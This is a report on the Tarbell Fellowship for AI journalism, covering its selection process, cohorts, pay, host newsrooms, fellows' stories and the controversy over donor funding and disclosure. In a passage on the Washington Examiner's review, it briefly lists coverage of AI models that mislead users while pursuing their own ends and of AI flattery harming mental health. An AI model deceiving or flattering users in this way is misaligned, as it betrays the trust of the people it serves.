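# The Tarbell Fellowship under Cillian Crosson: cohorts, newsroom placements and results

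## How the fellowship selects, trains and places reporters

The Tarbell Fellowship is a one-year program that trains journalists to report on artificial intelligence, then pays them to work in established newsrooms for nine months. It is run by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (Tarbell), a nonprofit that also funds individual reporting projects, offers residencies to senior writers and publishes *Transformer*, which covers AI. Fellows have worked at newsrooms including Time, Bloomberg, The Guardian, NBC News and the South China Morning Post. Much of Tarbell's money comes from donors who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, which helps explain why OpenAI has complained about a fairly small training program.

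Cillian Crosson founded the fellowship in 2022 and is Tarbell's executive director. According to a September 2025 fundraising appeal by the Tarbell Center, he had earlier gone through Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new nonprofits, and co-founded Training for Good and Talos Network. Training for Good ran fellowships leading into policy and journalism, and Talos Network prepares people for careers in European AI policy. Tarbell remains small, with 12 staff in October 2026 according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants.

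The fellowship began as a Training for Good project that covered AI among other topics. In the first call for applicants, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open (one-year journalism programme)*, Cillian_ and Training for Good (2022) sought early-career journalists who wanted to cover neglected topics such as global poverty and existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future. ("Cillian_" is Crosson's username on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.) A year later, Tarbell said in an application to prospective funders that its 2024 fellows would cover only AI. The application described the work of four members of the first cohort, only one of whom was going to report on risks from AI. Any total that counts fellows from the beginning therefore includes people Tarbell did not recruit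 as AI reporters.

### The case for journalism and for established outlets

Tarbell argues for paying reporters partly because AI regulation has gaps. When no regulator enforces AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, a reporter can at least expose a breach. Reporters can also trace corporate lobbying, recognise an accident as an early warning, and give officials reliable information. In its 2025 appeal, the Tarbell Center argued that newsrooms will not do enough of this without outside help. Investigations cost more than most outlets can afford, and a technology desk with few staff will cover model releases and funding deals before technical research or Chinese policy.

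In the appeal, Tarbell also gives a reason unrelated to money, which is that few journalists have engaged deeply with the evidence for AI risk, and many doubt that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or threaten society. An editor could accept all of Tarbell's points about newsroom budgets and still disagree with this one. It makes the fellowship partly an effort to change what reporters know and take seriously, as well as to hire more of them.

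Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, questioned the shortage, according to a November 2025 review that Manifund reproduces. Mowshowitz had no trouble finding technology reporting and was unsure that would-be AI reporters need fellowships, but was still content to see Tarbell receive more money because the sums per person are small and better journalism is generally useful.

Tarbell's operations director, Sawyer Bernath, gives the fullest explanation of why the fellowship focuses on newspapers and magazines when so many people get their news from podcasts and video. *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (Bernath, 2025), a personal post that Crosson did not review in advance, lists the ways people can learn that something has happened. They can see it themselves or hear from a friend who did, which does not scale. They can read an official statement, which serves whoever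 issued it, or a professional reporter's account. Podcasters and streamers mostly discuss events that somebody else has established, so on this view they depend on reporting. Bernath adds that people who distrust a newspaper's framing usually still accept that the event it describes took place.

In a footnote, Bernath limits the claim to specific, isolated events. The claim applies much less to analysis, opinion, framing or the choice of what to cover. That is a considerable concession in AI reporting, where people often disagree about what an AI system's behavior means even when they agree about what it did.

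Tarbell has also been less strict in practice than Bernath described. The hosts it announced for 2025 included the newsletters ChinaTalk, Platformer and UnderstandingAI, as well as the Los Angeles Times and Time. By early 2026 it was considering podcasting, video and Substack fellowships. In October 2026 its separate grants program awarded $480,000 to "Machine Gods", a video-first show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026).

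### From application to newsroom

The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page gives the selection timetable for the cohort that starts in 2027. Applications opened on September 28, 2026 and closed on November 22. Applicants who advance take a work test in December or January, then interview with Tarbell in January or February. Newsrooms interview candidates in February and March, and the final selection follows in late March.

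That order gives host editors a say in who becomes a fellow. Tarbell's process was different at first. For 2024, it planned to choose its fellows in early January, then help each one find an outlet by March.

Tarbell has published less about what it looks for at each stage. *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* (Cillian_, 2023), the call for the 2024 cohort, asked for a CV, short essays and one to three writing samples, and estimated the form would take an hour. Crosson wanted people with a deep understanding of AI who might become exceptional journalists, and promised to put potential ahead of experience. Work on a student newspaper counted as newsroom experience.

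Tarbell has since changed how it describes the ideal applicant. In its call for 2025, *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, it wanted people who "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later, in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (2025) wanted people "thinking deeply about the implications" of AI, a description that could also fit a sceptic. Tarbell's website rules out ideology as a criterion, according to *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a Washington Examiner investigation from late 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 call, unless Tarbell was describing likely applicants rather than setting a requirement.

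Bernath's post gives some reasons to believe that Tarbell does not want a uniform group. Bernath wrote that Tarbell is probably wrong about some things and would not find out by backing only people who agree with it. Placing a reporter preoccupied with human extinction at every outlet would also invite the accusation, which Bernath considered fair, that Tarbell was manipulating the press. Bernath's third reason was that editors are far more interested in ordinary AI stories than in stories about extinction. These are one employee's views, but the last point is a practical constraint because editors control what they publish.

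Immigration law further limits who can take part. The partner newsrooms are in Hong Kong, London, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington, and the Tarbell Center says it seldom sponsors visas, and only with the outlet's approval. Fellows also cannot study for a degree during the year.

Training starts with a remote course, AI Journalism Fundamentals, which in 2027 runs from June 7 to August 6. The course takes up nine weeks of what Tarbell describes as a three-month program, and the summit and the gaps around the course fill the rest. Fellows study full time, with guest lectures and graded assignments on both AI and journalism. The 2024 version ran for eight weeks at about ten hours a week and covered the technical basics and governance of AI. The course now takes roughly four times as many hours. The Tarbell Center's *Program Director, Fellowship*, a job advertisement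 from early 2026, lists past speakers including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Roose.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has dealt with several Tarbell journalists as a source. In a comment under the Tarbell Center's 2025 appeal, he wrote that they were less experienced than their senior colleagues but often better prepared. He said they had read the paper in question, made fewer factual errors and asked critical questions. His account may be partial, since he was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time. It also doesn't show whether the journalists were better prepared because of the course or because the fellowship chose people who already knew the subject.

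After the course, fellows attend a week-long summit with speakers, workshops and networking, provisionally set for August 16 to 20 in 2027. Tarbell pays for travel and lodging. The first two cohorts spent two weeks in Oxford instead, and Tarbell moved the event to the San Francisco Bay Area for 2025.

Fellows then report from a newsroom from September to May. Tarbell may fund an extension at the same outlet, currently for up to one more year. In the program's early days, the foundation Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave Training for Good a $575,000 grant that included money for one of the fellows at the time to stay on.

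Tarbell pays the fellow throughout the placement, and the host's editors direct the work. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, attributes this to people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge. Tani wrote that The Verge treats fellows much like junior employees. The attraction for hosts is clear, since they gain a reporter without paying the salary. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC News took on its fellow about a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025. The later dispute centres on whether outside pay can leave coverage unaffected.

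### Cohorts, pay and hosts

No single public list covers every fellow, so the table below combines calls for applicants, fundraising documents and press reports. Tarbell usually names a few hosts and adds "and many others", so an outlet missing from a row may still have hosted a fellow.

| Cohort | Fellows | Pay offered | Known hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 full-time fellows, per Tarbell; 7 fellows, per Cillian_ | Up to $50,000 | Time (three fellows), Coda (one); one more freelanced with the New Yorker |
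| 2024 | 7, per Washington Examiner | $35,000 to $50,000 | MIT Technology Review, Time, Euractiv, The Information, Lawfare |
| 2025 | 16, per Washington Examiner | Up to $50,000 in the call; up to $70,000 in an appeal of September 2025 | Bloomberg, The Guardian, MIT Technology Review, Time, NBC News, The Verge, South China Morning Post, ChinaTalk |
| 2026 | Unknown; 20 in the job advertisement of early 2026 | $60,000 to $80,000; senior fellows $90,000 to $110,000 | Unknown |
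| 2027-28 | Selection due in March 2027 | $75,000 to $120,000; senior fellows $115,000 to $135,000 | Not yet settled |

The two figures for 2023 probably differ because one covers only full-time fellows, though neither document accounts for the other two people. Both documents list more than 950 applicants. Tarbell expected to take five fellows in 2024 but took seven. The hosts in the 2024 row come from *Tarbell is hiring for 3 roles*, a mid-2024 advertisement.

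The 2025 row omits several outlets that Tarbell announced before the cohort started. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* listed 12 host organisations, including the Los Angeles Times, The Information, Lawfare, Platformer, The Dispatch, Euractiv and UnderstandingAI. It did not list Bloomberg, The Guardian or NBC News, which all appear in later accounts of where fellows went, including the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's own call for 2026 and Media Rights Agenda's *Tarbell Fellowship Opens 2026 Applications for Aspiring AI Journalists*. The roster evidently changed between the announcement and September. The Los Angeles Times, The Information and Lawfare have hosted fellows at some point, but the announcement is the only evidence for Platformer, The Dispatch and UnderstandingAI.

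Tarbell has named some of the reporters. In September 2025 the Tarbell Center gave six examples:

- Rocket Drew at The Information
- Aisha Down at The Guardian
- Vincent Chow at the South China Morning Post
- Harry Booth at Time
- Jakub Kraus at Lawfare
- Nilesh Christopher at the Los Angeles Times

It did not assign them to cohorts, and extensions make it risky to guess. Time, for example, had three fellows in 2023 and hosted again in both 2024 and 2025, yet Tani counted only four there in all. The numbers fit if one reporter stayed for a second year and so accounts for Time being listed in two rows of the table.

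In the same appeal, Tarbell claimed 25 placements to date. The cohorts add up to 30 fellows, or 28 if only the five full-time members of the first cohort are counted. Tarbell specified placements "at leading outlets", so it may have left out fellows who freelanced or went to smaller outlets, but it did not explain the difference.

Maximum pay stayed at $50,000 through the first three calls, then rose to $80,000 for early-career fellows in 2026 and $120,000 for 2027-28. The comparison is rough because early calls tied the stipend to the nine months in the newsroom, while the current page doesn't make clear whether the salaries it lists are annual. Those salaries vary with experience and the local cost of living. Tarbell also raised the experience requirement for senior fellows from five years to seven. The program began by favouring potential over experience, but now competes for people with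 established careers.

### Partner newsrooms and a placement that failed

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center displayed nearly 30 logos under the heading "Our partner newsrooms", including those of NPR, The Seattle Times, Scientific American, Fortune, TechCrunch, USA Today, CNBC and Rest of World. A logo's presence does not mean that a fellow has worked at the outlet. NPR's Power and Influence team, for instance, also received $250,000 from Tarbell's institutional grants program, as Roush reported, and that grant is unrelated to hosting a fellow.

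Elsewhere on the page, Tarbell names CBS News, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, MIT Technology Review and Time as past hosts. The earlier lists don't include CBS News or the Bureau. Either could have joined with the 2026 cohort, whose placements began in September, or taken a 2025 fellow without appearing in Tarbell's selective examples.

Host newsrooms can end a placement early, and at least one has done so without publishing any of the fellow's work. Semafor, a news site, had a Tarbell fellow on staff in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks. Tani, Semafor's media editor, reported this in the article about Tarbell's funding, but did not name the fellow or say why the agreement ended.

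### Demand and capacity

Applications have grown more slowly than places. More than 950 people applied for the five to seven places in the first cohort, and well under 1% were accepted. For 2026 the Tarbell Center reported that it received more than 1,600 applications and selected 20 fellows, about 1.25%. The same advertisement says the new director should find the "top 0.1%", which would be one or two of 1,600 applicants.

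That advertisement also gives the best public account of how large Tarbell wants the fellowship to be. It cites more than 25 newsroom partnerships and $6.5 million in secured funding through 2027. The new director would manage two people and a budget of at least $3.5 million, and would expand the program from 15 fellows a year to more than 30 in their first year. The advertisement gives the present size as 15 in one place and 20 in another. Most likely, 15 refers to the fellows then in newsrooms (one fewer than the 16 in the 2025 class), 20 to the incoming 2026 cohort, and 30 to the cohort after that.

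Tarbell appears to have enough money for that expansion, but not much to spare. Thirty fellows would cost $2.25 million at the bottom of the 2027-28 pay range and $3.6 million at the top, if the published figures are what each fellow receives. Tarbell would also have to pay for senior fellows, staff and the summit. The number of newsroom places may limit the expansion more than money does. With about 25 partners, some newsrooms would need to take two fellows if there were more than 30, and several fellows from earlier years may still be filling places on extensions. The logos Tarbell has added since then suggest that it has been recruiting outlets as well as reporters.

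## What fellows and alumni have reported

Tarbell's fundraising material makes it hard to match fellows to their articles. In its September 2025 appeal, the Tarbell Center named six fellows but none of their stories. On a companion page on the donation site Every.org, it listed 12 "stories we're proud to have supported" without naming the authors. It also didn't separate fellows' stories from those it paid for through Tarbell Grants, its program for single reporting projects. Newsrooms' author pages and follow-up coverage supply some of the missing information.

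### Britain's "phantom investments"

An investigation that The Guardian published on March 9, 2026, has the best-documented aftermath. The newspaper found that Britain's multibillion-pound AI drive was full of "phantom investments" and shaky accounting, according to AInauten News' *Revealed* (2026), an aggregator's summary. Some of the data centres were rented, and the site of a promised supercomputer in Essex was still a scaffolding yard. The trade publication Capacity followed up the next day with *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), which reports the Guardian's argument that the facilities may not be new investments and that jobs are unaccounted for.

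The investigation may be by Aisha Down, whom Tarbell named as its fellow at The Guardian, but AInauten News and Capacity credit only the newspaper. It fits Down's subjects, which include technology, energy and infrastructure according to *Aisha Down*, an automatically compiled profile on Journalist.net. The dates also fit, since the Tarbell Fellowship's call for its 2025 cohort scheduled placements from September 2025 to May 2026, and a member of that cohort would still have been a fellow in March.

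On March 10, the day after publication, the government received two parliamentary questions about Nscale, the company behind the Essex project. One was whether anyone had signed a formal contract to build the data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nscale* (2026), a copy of the parliamentary record. The other, also on Parallel Parliament, was what due diligence the technology department had done before it announced Nscale's proposed $2.5 billion investment in 2025. Neither question mentions The Guardian, but the timing makes a connection likely.

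Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, gave the same reply to both questions later that month. He said that the lead private investor should confirm the plans for any private project, and that the government engages regularly with the sector. That was a reasonable way to decline the question about the contract, but it did not answer the question about due diligence, which concerned the department's own conduct.

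Freya Pratty of the technology news site Sifted later reported on delays at Nscale. OpenAI had suspended the company's other British project, in Northumberland, blaming high energy costs. Pratty also cited estimates from the research provider Sightline Climate that 26% of data centre capacity was delayed in 2025 and that 30% to 50% of the global capacity expected for 2026 could be delayed. Sightline pointed to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition.

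These figures weaken one part of the Guardian's case, because when delays are this common, an empty site is poor evidence that an investment was never real. Delays do not explain why rented data centres would appear in announcements of new investment. That charge concerns accounting and is the more serious one against the government. There is no record that the investigation led the government to correct its figures or change its policy.

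### Child safety and consumer technology

Tarbell's list of 12 stories includes "Attorneys General Reprimand OpenAI for Child Safety", published in The Information. Rocket Drew is the most likely author because he is the only fellow Tarbell named at that outlet. Tarbell did not say whether Drew was then in a first placement or on an extension.

State attorneys general wrote to technology companies on August 25, 2025, ending with a warning: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They also said regulators had moved too slowly against the harms of earlier technologies. The Information covered their action, and the Associated Press reported the warnings in a story that WHYY republished as *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Because The Information's story was about the attorneys general's action, that action cannot count as a result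 of the story. No other effect of the story is on record.

Down was still writing for The Guardian in August 2026, when it published "Social media on trial as $200bn case against Facebook and Instagram begins". Twenty-nine US states have taken Meta to trial in Oakland, California. Prosecutors allege that the company deliberately designed both platforms to be addictive and aimed them at children, and they are seeking up to $200 billion. Down writes that the case focuses partly on recommender algorithms, the software that decides which posts each user sees.

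If Down belonged to the 2025 cohort, the regular placement had ended by then. Down could have been an alumnus on the newspaper's payroll or a fellow on an extension, since Tarbell was willing to fund extensions of up to 24 months for that cohort. The article counts as alumni work only in the first case. It covered the opening of the trial in a case the states had already brought, and it has no documented effect of its own.

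Elissa Welle's work at The Verge shows how ordinary some of a fellow's output can be. Welle joined in 2025 as an AI reporter covering the technology, the companies that make it and the policies that shape it. A recent item on the author page, The Verge's *Elissa Welle*, is a first-person post complaining that Nike's "mind-body" shoes hurt. Welle has a doctorate in biomedical engineering, with research on brain-computer interfaces, which may have helped in judging the shoes, but the post has little to do with the risks of advanced AI. It fits Tani's report that The Verge treats fellows much like junior staff.

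### Fellowship stories and grant stories

In its September appeal, the Tarbell Center identified three of the 12 stories on its Every.org list as grant projects. The outlet is the main evidence of how the center supported the other nine. Fast Company, FedScoop, Solomon and WIRED are not known to have hosted fellows, so grants probably paid for their stories. Time and The Information have both hosted fellows.

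| Subject of the story | Outlet | Tarbell program |
|---|---|---|
| The defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico | Grants |
| AI and energy ("Power Hungry") | MIT Technology Review | Grants |
| How to evaluate the safety of AI models | Le Monde | Grants |
| Security experts' fears about AI agents | Fast Company | Probably grants |
| US government interest in Elon Musk's Grok | FedScoop | Probably grants |
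| A US AI company that dodged fines in Europe | Solomon | Probably grants |
| People betting on AI gambling agents | WIRED | Probably grants |
| The risk that AI could engineer a pandemic | Time | Probably fellowship |
| The lack of reliable safety tests for AI | Time | Probably fellowship |
| Attorneys general and OpenAI | The Information | Probably fellowship |
| How to build a better AI benchmark | MIT Technology Review | Unclear |
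| A leading AI scientist's move from the US to China | The Guardian | Unclear |

MIT Technology Review has hosted fellows and published a grant project, so its benchmark story could have come from either program. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has also done both. The Guardian's first known fellows arrived with the 2025 cohort, around the time Tarbell was raising this money, so its profile of the scientist could also have come from either program.

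On this reading, at least three of the stories, and probably seven, came from grants, and perhaps only three came from the fellowship. Donors who took the list as a sample of fellows' work would have been looking mostly at stories from outside the fellowship.

The stories cover varied subjects, and some evidently took digging. FedScoop, for instance, used the code-sharing site GitHub to show that the General Services Administration, which handles procurement for much of the US government, was interested in Grok. Three of the 12 stories deal with testing AI systems. None of the headlines is about a benefit of AI, even though the Tarbell Center tells donors on the same page that advanced AI could fuel medical breakthroughs and speed up science. Tarbell picked these stories to attract donations, so the imbalance may have more to do with what it thinks donors value than with what fellows write.

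The same mixing affects Tarbell's headline claim that it has "supported 50+ journalists to cover AI at top newsrooms". The Tarbell Center breaks that figure into 25 fellowship placements, more than 25 grant projects and three residencies for senior journalists. Roughly half of the total is therefore projects rather than journalists. Two of the three residents also don't fit the description well. Nathaniel Popper, a former New York Times correspondent, spent six months researching AI and exploring possible projects before becoming an editor at Bloomberg. Shakeel Hashim, previously of The Economist, went on to run Tarbell's own *Transformer*.

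Tarbell chooses its fellows but leaves the host's editors to direct their reporting, whereas with grants it chooses the projects and tells applicants which subjects it prefers. Its January 2026 call asked for work that would hold leading AI companies accountable, trace the influences on AI policy or investigate how governments and militaries use AI. The Anduril story would have suited that call well. Tarbell can therefore claim more credit for the existence of a grant-funded story than for a fellow's story, but it is also more open to the charge of steering coverage.

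The grants are much smaller than a fellow's stipend, however. They ranged from $1,000 to $15,000 in 2025, and the maximum rose to $20,000 in 2026. Both freelancers and staff reporters can apply, and the money can cover any reporting cost, including a journalist's time. If MIT Technology Review's grant was within the advertised range, it probably paid for only a small part of the magazine's energy series.

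Even a trade news site has confused the grants with the fellowship. Talking Biz News, which covers business journalism, ran the call for grant applications under the headline *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026), although the article covers only grants for reporting projects.

Tarbell's newer institutional grants will make combined story totals even harder to interpret. Tarbell has pledged $10 million for AI journalism through the end of 2027 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). If it counts every episode of the video show "Machine Gods" as a supported story, the grant for that show could add more to the total than a fellow does in a year.

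### Output and causation

A published article shows that a reporter finished a piece of work and that an editor thought it worth running. To show that Tarbell caused the article, one also needs evidence of what the reporter and the newsroom would have done without Tarbell's money.

Nilesh Christopher's move to the Los Angeles Times shows why those two questions can have different answers. Christopher began covering AI there in September 2025 with support from a Tarbell senior fellowship, according to *Christopher to cover AI for LA Times* (Roush, 2025). By then Christopher had been the South Asia correspondent for Rest of World, had written for Wired, The Atlantic and the BBC, and had just finished a Nieman Fellowship, a year-long program for journalists at Harvard. Someone with that record would very likely have kept reporting on technology without the Tarbell fellowship, but the Los Angeles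 Times might not have added another AI reporter. In that case, Tarbell changed where the articles appeared and perhaps what they covered.

Welle had also written about science and health for Reuters, Stat News and other outlets before joining The Verge. Crediting Tarbell with every article that reporters like these publish as fellows would overstate how much journalism it adds overall. It could also understate how much AI coverage it adds, if they would otherwise have written about something else.

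Tarbell's contribution also depends on the kind of story. The Associated Press also covered the attorneys general's warnings, so The Information's story probably added little unless it contained details that other reports lacked. The Guardian investigation, which involved checking whether announced data centres exist, is less likely to have had a substitute. If Down wrote it, Tarbell is more likely to have made that article possible than The Information's story, though the Guardian might have assigned it to somebody already on staff.

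Tarbell could test some of this with information it already collects. It could compare the later AI coverage of finalists who narrowly missed out with that of the fellows, though the comparison would be imperfect because the two groups still differ. It could also ask host editors, before each placement begins, which stories they expect to drop if no fellow arrives. Their answers would be more useful then than after the fellow's articles are published, when editors may be hoping for another free reporter.

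## The dispute over who pays the reporters

### The NBC News article

The argument over Tarbell's funding became public because of a story by its fellow at NBC News. In October 2025, NBC reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, as part of its court battle with Elon Musk. Futurism, a technology news site, later relayed the account of one recipient, Tyler Johnston, founder of the advocacy group The Midas Project. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to.

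Other journalists also covered the subpoenas, so the evidence for them did not come only from a reporter whose salary Tarbell paid. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode, had received two in early August, one for Encode and one for himself. Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding.

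OpenAI complained about that salary. As Tani reported, company representatives privately told NBC that Tarbell was paying the author and that some of its money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks. The institute was also one of the OpenAI critics in the story, so it had indirectly helped to pay for an article about its own dispute with the company. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. According to the Washington Examiner, it covers both Tarbell's payments to the fellow and the institute's donations to Tarbell.

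OpenAI had a fair point, because readers should have had that information from the start. But the omission does not make the article wrong. Neither Tani nor the Examiner mentions a factual error, and OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint. Crosson called it "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. An unnamed executive at an outlet that has worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy instead of looking at itself. Both replies defend the reporting without addressing the missing disclosure, the strongest part of the complaint.

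### Where the money comes from

The institute gave Tarbell $150,000, according to Manifund, about 0.6% of the nearly $26 million Tarbell had received by fall 2026. The share was larger when NBC published its story, because the total includes later grants, but Open Philanthropy was already Tarbell's largest donor. Tarbell's closer financial link to the institute is Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer and institute co-founder, who has given Tarbell $2.1 million.

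| Funder | Amount recorded by Manifund | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $23,100,930 in five grants | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 in three grants | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven individuals or couples | $39,193 | 0.2% |
| Total, 2022 to September 2026 | $25,993,457 | |

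These sums cover everything Tarbell does, including grants and *Transformer*, so they are not the cost of the fellowship.

Tarbell's own figures are less exact because it reports donations in bands. The Examiner found both the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, in the $100,000 to $1 million band. The institute's $150,000 falls within that range. Tallinn's gifts before September 2026 total about $1.3 million, too much for the band unless one of them arrived after Tarbell compiled its list or did not go through the fund.

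Manifund's total is also incomplete. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory last updated in July 2026, names 11 Tarbell donors. Manifund also lists 11, but only the four largest appear on both lists. The directory gives no amounts for its other seven, which include ACX Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. The $26 million is therefore a minimum, and Coefficient's true share is probably a little below 89%. It would fall to 80% only if the missing donors had given $2.9 million in total.

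Fox News put Coefficient's support much lower, at more than $4.7 million, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws mainly on the financial blog ZeroHedge. Fox may have counted only some of the five grants that Manifund lists.

Dependence on one donor matters even if that donor never comments on a story. The other donors on Manifund's list have together given Tarbell about $2.9 million since 2022, less than one year of the fellowship's current budget. Coefficient could end the program in its present form by not renewing a grant. Broader fundraising would reduce that risk, but Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, argued against it in a review on Manifund. He wrote that charities in the effective altruism community should not try very hard to raise money outside Open Philanthropy, because the competition hurts them all. That is poor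 advice for a journalism funder that wants to look independent, though it may save donors time.

### What the critics have shown

The Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 cohort and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. Fellows wrote about chatbots that could encourage self-harm or eating disorders, risks to sensitive data, deepfakes, and models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends. They also covered cheating with AI, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use. The Examiner argued that many of these angles are popular with AI safety advocates in effective altruism, and that donors were in effect paying to amplify their own concerns.

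The review shows that fellows often write about the harms of AI, but it gives no counts and does not compare fellows with other reporters on the same beat. Any AI reporter in 2025 would have written about regulation and chatbot safety. Cheating, bigotry and energy use also fit the theory badly, because they have little to do with the fear that AI could destroy humanity, which supposedly motivates the donors.

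A better test would be to take AI stories by fellows and by staff reporters at the same outlets in the same months, remove the bylines, and have readers classify each story's subject and slant. If fellows wrote more about catastrophic risk, the reason could still be that outlets give them different assignments. Comparing subjects alone would not be enough, because an article about AI safety can be sceptical of the people who worry about it.

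The Examiner did find favourable stories. In October 2025, the fellow at the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese technology company had made its research more efficient with AI. A few days later, the same fellow covered a study suggesting that flattery by AI models could harm mental health. The Examiner treated the second story as a qualification of the first, but one would expect a reporter following the news to write both. The Examiner also acknowledged that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives editors a reason to run such stories whoever pays the reporters.

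In 2026 the criticism shifted from effective altruism to Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient, was an early investor in Anthropic. In August, the Fox News article *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026) tied the fellowship's donors to the company. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the Examiner, made a broader argument about groups that warn of AI's harms. This charge is more serious than the ideological one because an investor in one AI company could gain from damaging coverage of another.

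Tani found that the fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some of them critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some of their work was positive about AI. This is hard to reconcile with a simple scheme to help Anthropic, since fellows serving the company would be expected not to criticize it. However, Tani did not list or count the articles, so a milder imbalance remains possible.

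Tani nevertheless advised editors to think twice before taking reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view on one of the world's biggest stories. This argument holds even if no article is biased, because trust in the media is at a record low and readers who learn about the funding later may doubt accurate work. Tani saw the fellowship as part of a wider loosening of old boundaries, in which outlets also take a cut of the sales of products they recommend. A leading thinker on the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

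OpenAI also pays for fellows in newsrooms. In September 2026 it doubled its support for the Lenfest Institute's AI and local news fellowships (Werdmuller, 2026, *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*). Werdmuller, who hired two of these fellows while running technology at ProPublica, never felt a need to abandon that newsroom's caution about AI. The Lenfest program helps newsrooms explore AI as a tool, so its fellows are less likely than Tarbell's to report on their funder. OpenAI therefore can't consistently object to outside money in newsrooms as such, though it can object to an undisclosed conflict.

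### What a firewall can prevent

In journalism, a firewall is a rule that keeps funders out of coverage decisions. Proof News, a nonprofit outlet, uses standard wording from the Institute for Nonprofit News, under which the newsroom keeps full authority over its content and separates coverage decisions from all sources of revenue. Tarbell's firewall has to work across more organisations, because the money goes from donors to Tarbell and then to a reporter employed elsewhere.

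Crosson told the Examiner that Tarbell is editorially independent of its donors, and told Tani that it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" at host newsrooms. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's communications director, said the foundation has no involvement in coverage decisions. Bajekal used to be executive editor of Time, a frequent host, so she knows how a host newsroom works but is hardly a neutral judge of the arrangement. People at the host newsrooms have given the same account. Nobody has produced evidence of a donor or Tarbell ordering, changing or stopping a fellow's story.

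A firewall can prevent that kind of interference. Tarbell can refuse to pass on a donor's request for a friendly profile, and it cannot impose an angle if only the host's editors assign stories. In the NBC case, no one has alleged that the Future of Life Institute asked for the article or knew about it in advance.

But Tarbell can affect coverage without giving orders. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and media, argued that it had already used its influence when it selected the fellows. In its 2025 call for applications, for instance, Tarbell favoured people worried about AI. Editors can reject a finalist but cannot pick someone Tarbell has turned down.

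Training can shape which experts a reporter calls and which claims seem plausible. Better-informed reporters may well write more accurate stories, but a course can improve accuracy and still pass on its designers' sense of what is important. Tarbell also wants journalists to take transformative AI more seriously. That goal concerns what reporters believe, so a firewall around individual stories does not limit it.

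The choice of beat probably has the largest effect. A host that accepts a fellow gets a reporter to cover AI and cannot use the money for reporting on housing or local courts instead. The outlet will very likely publish more about AI as a result, even if its editors make all the decisions about each article. Extensions add a subtler pressure because Tarbell decides whether to pay for another year. A fellow who wants to stay and an editor who wants to keep a free reporter both have a reason not to upset Tarbell.

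None of this makes the fellowship improper. Tarbell asks donors for money on the grounds that newsrooms would otherwise neglect important AI stories, so the program's purpose is to affect coverage. Tarbell can reasonably say that nobody outside the newsroom decides what a particular article contains, but it cannot also say that its funding has no effect on coverage.

### What readers are told

Disclosure matters because readers cannot check whether a firewall held. Practice varies between outlets. NBC added its note only after the complaint, and Briceno reported in August 2026 that Time and The Verge were not disclosing who paid their AI reporters. A line on an author's profile would tell curious readers about the fellowship, but someone who reads a single article may never see it. It is more important to disclose in the story itself, as NBC did, that a donor is also a subject.

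Such conflicts will recur because Tarbell's donors are part of the field its fellows cover. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, has been both a source for Tarbell journalists and a donor. Coefficient supports many organisations concerned with AI risk, including, according to the Examiner, the Future of Life Institute. When a fellow quotes an expert from one of these organisations, the fellow's main funder may also fund the expert's employer. Disclosing every such link would clutter articles, but a workable rule could require disclosure for Tarbell's direct donors and any company in which a major donor has a large stake.

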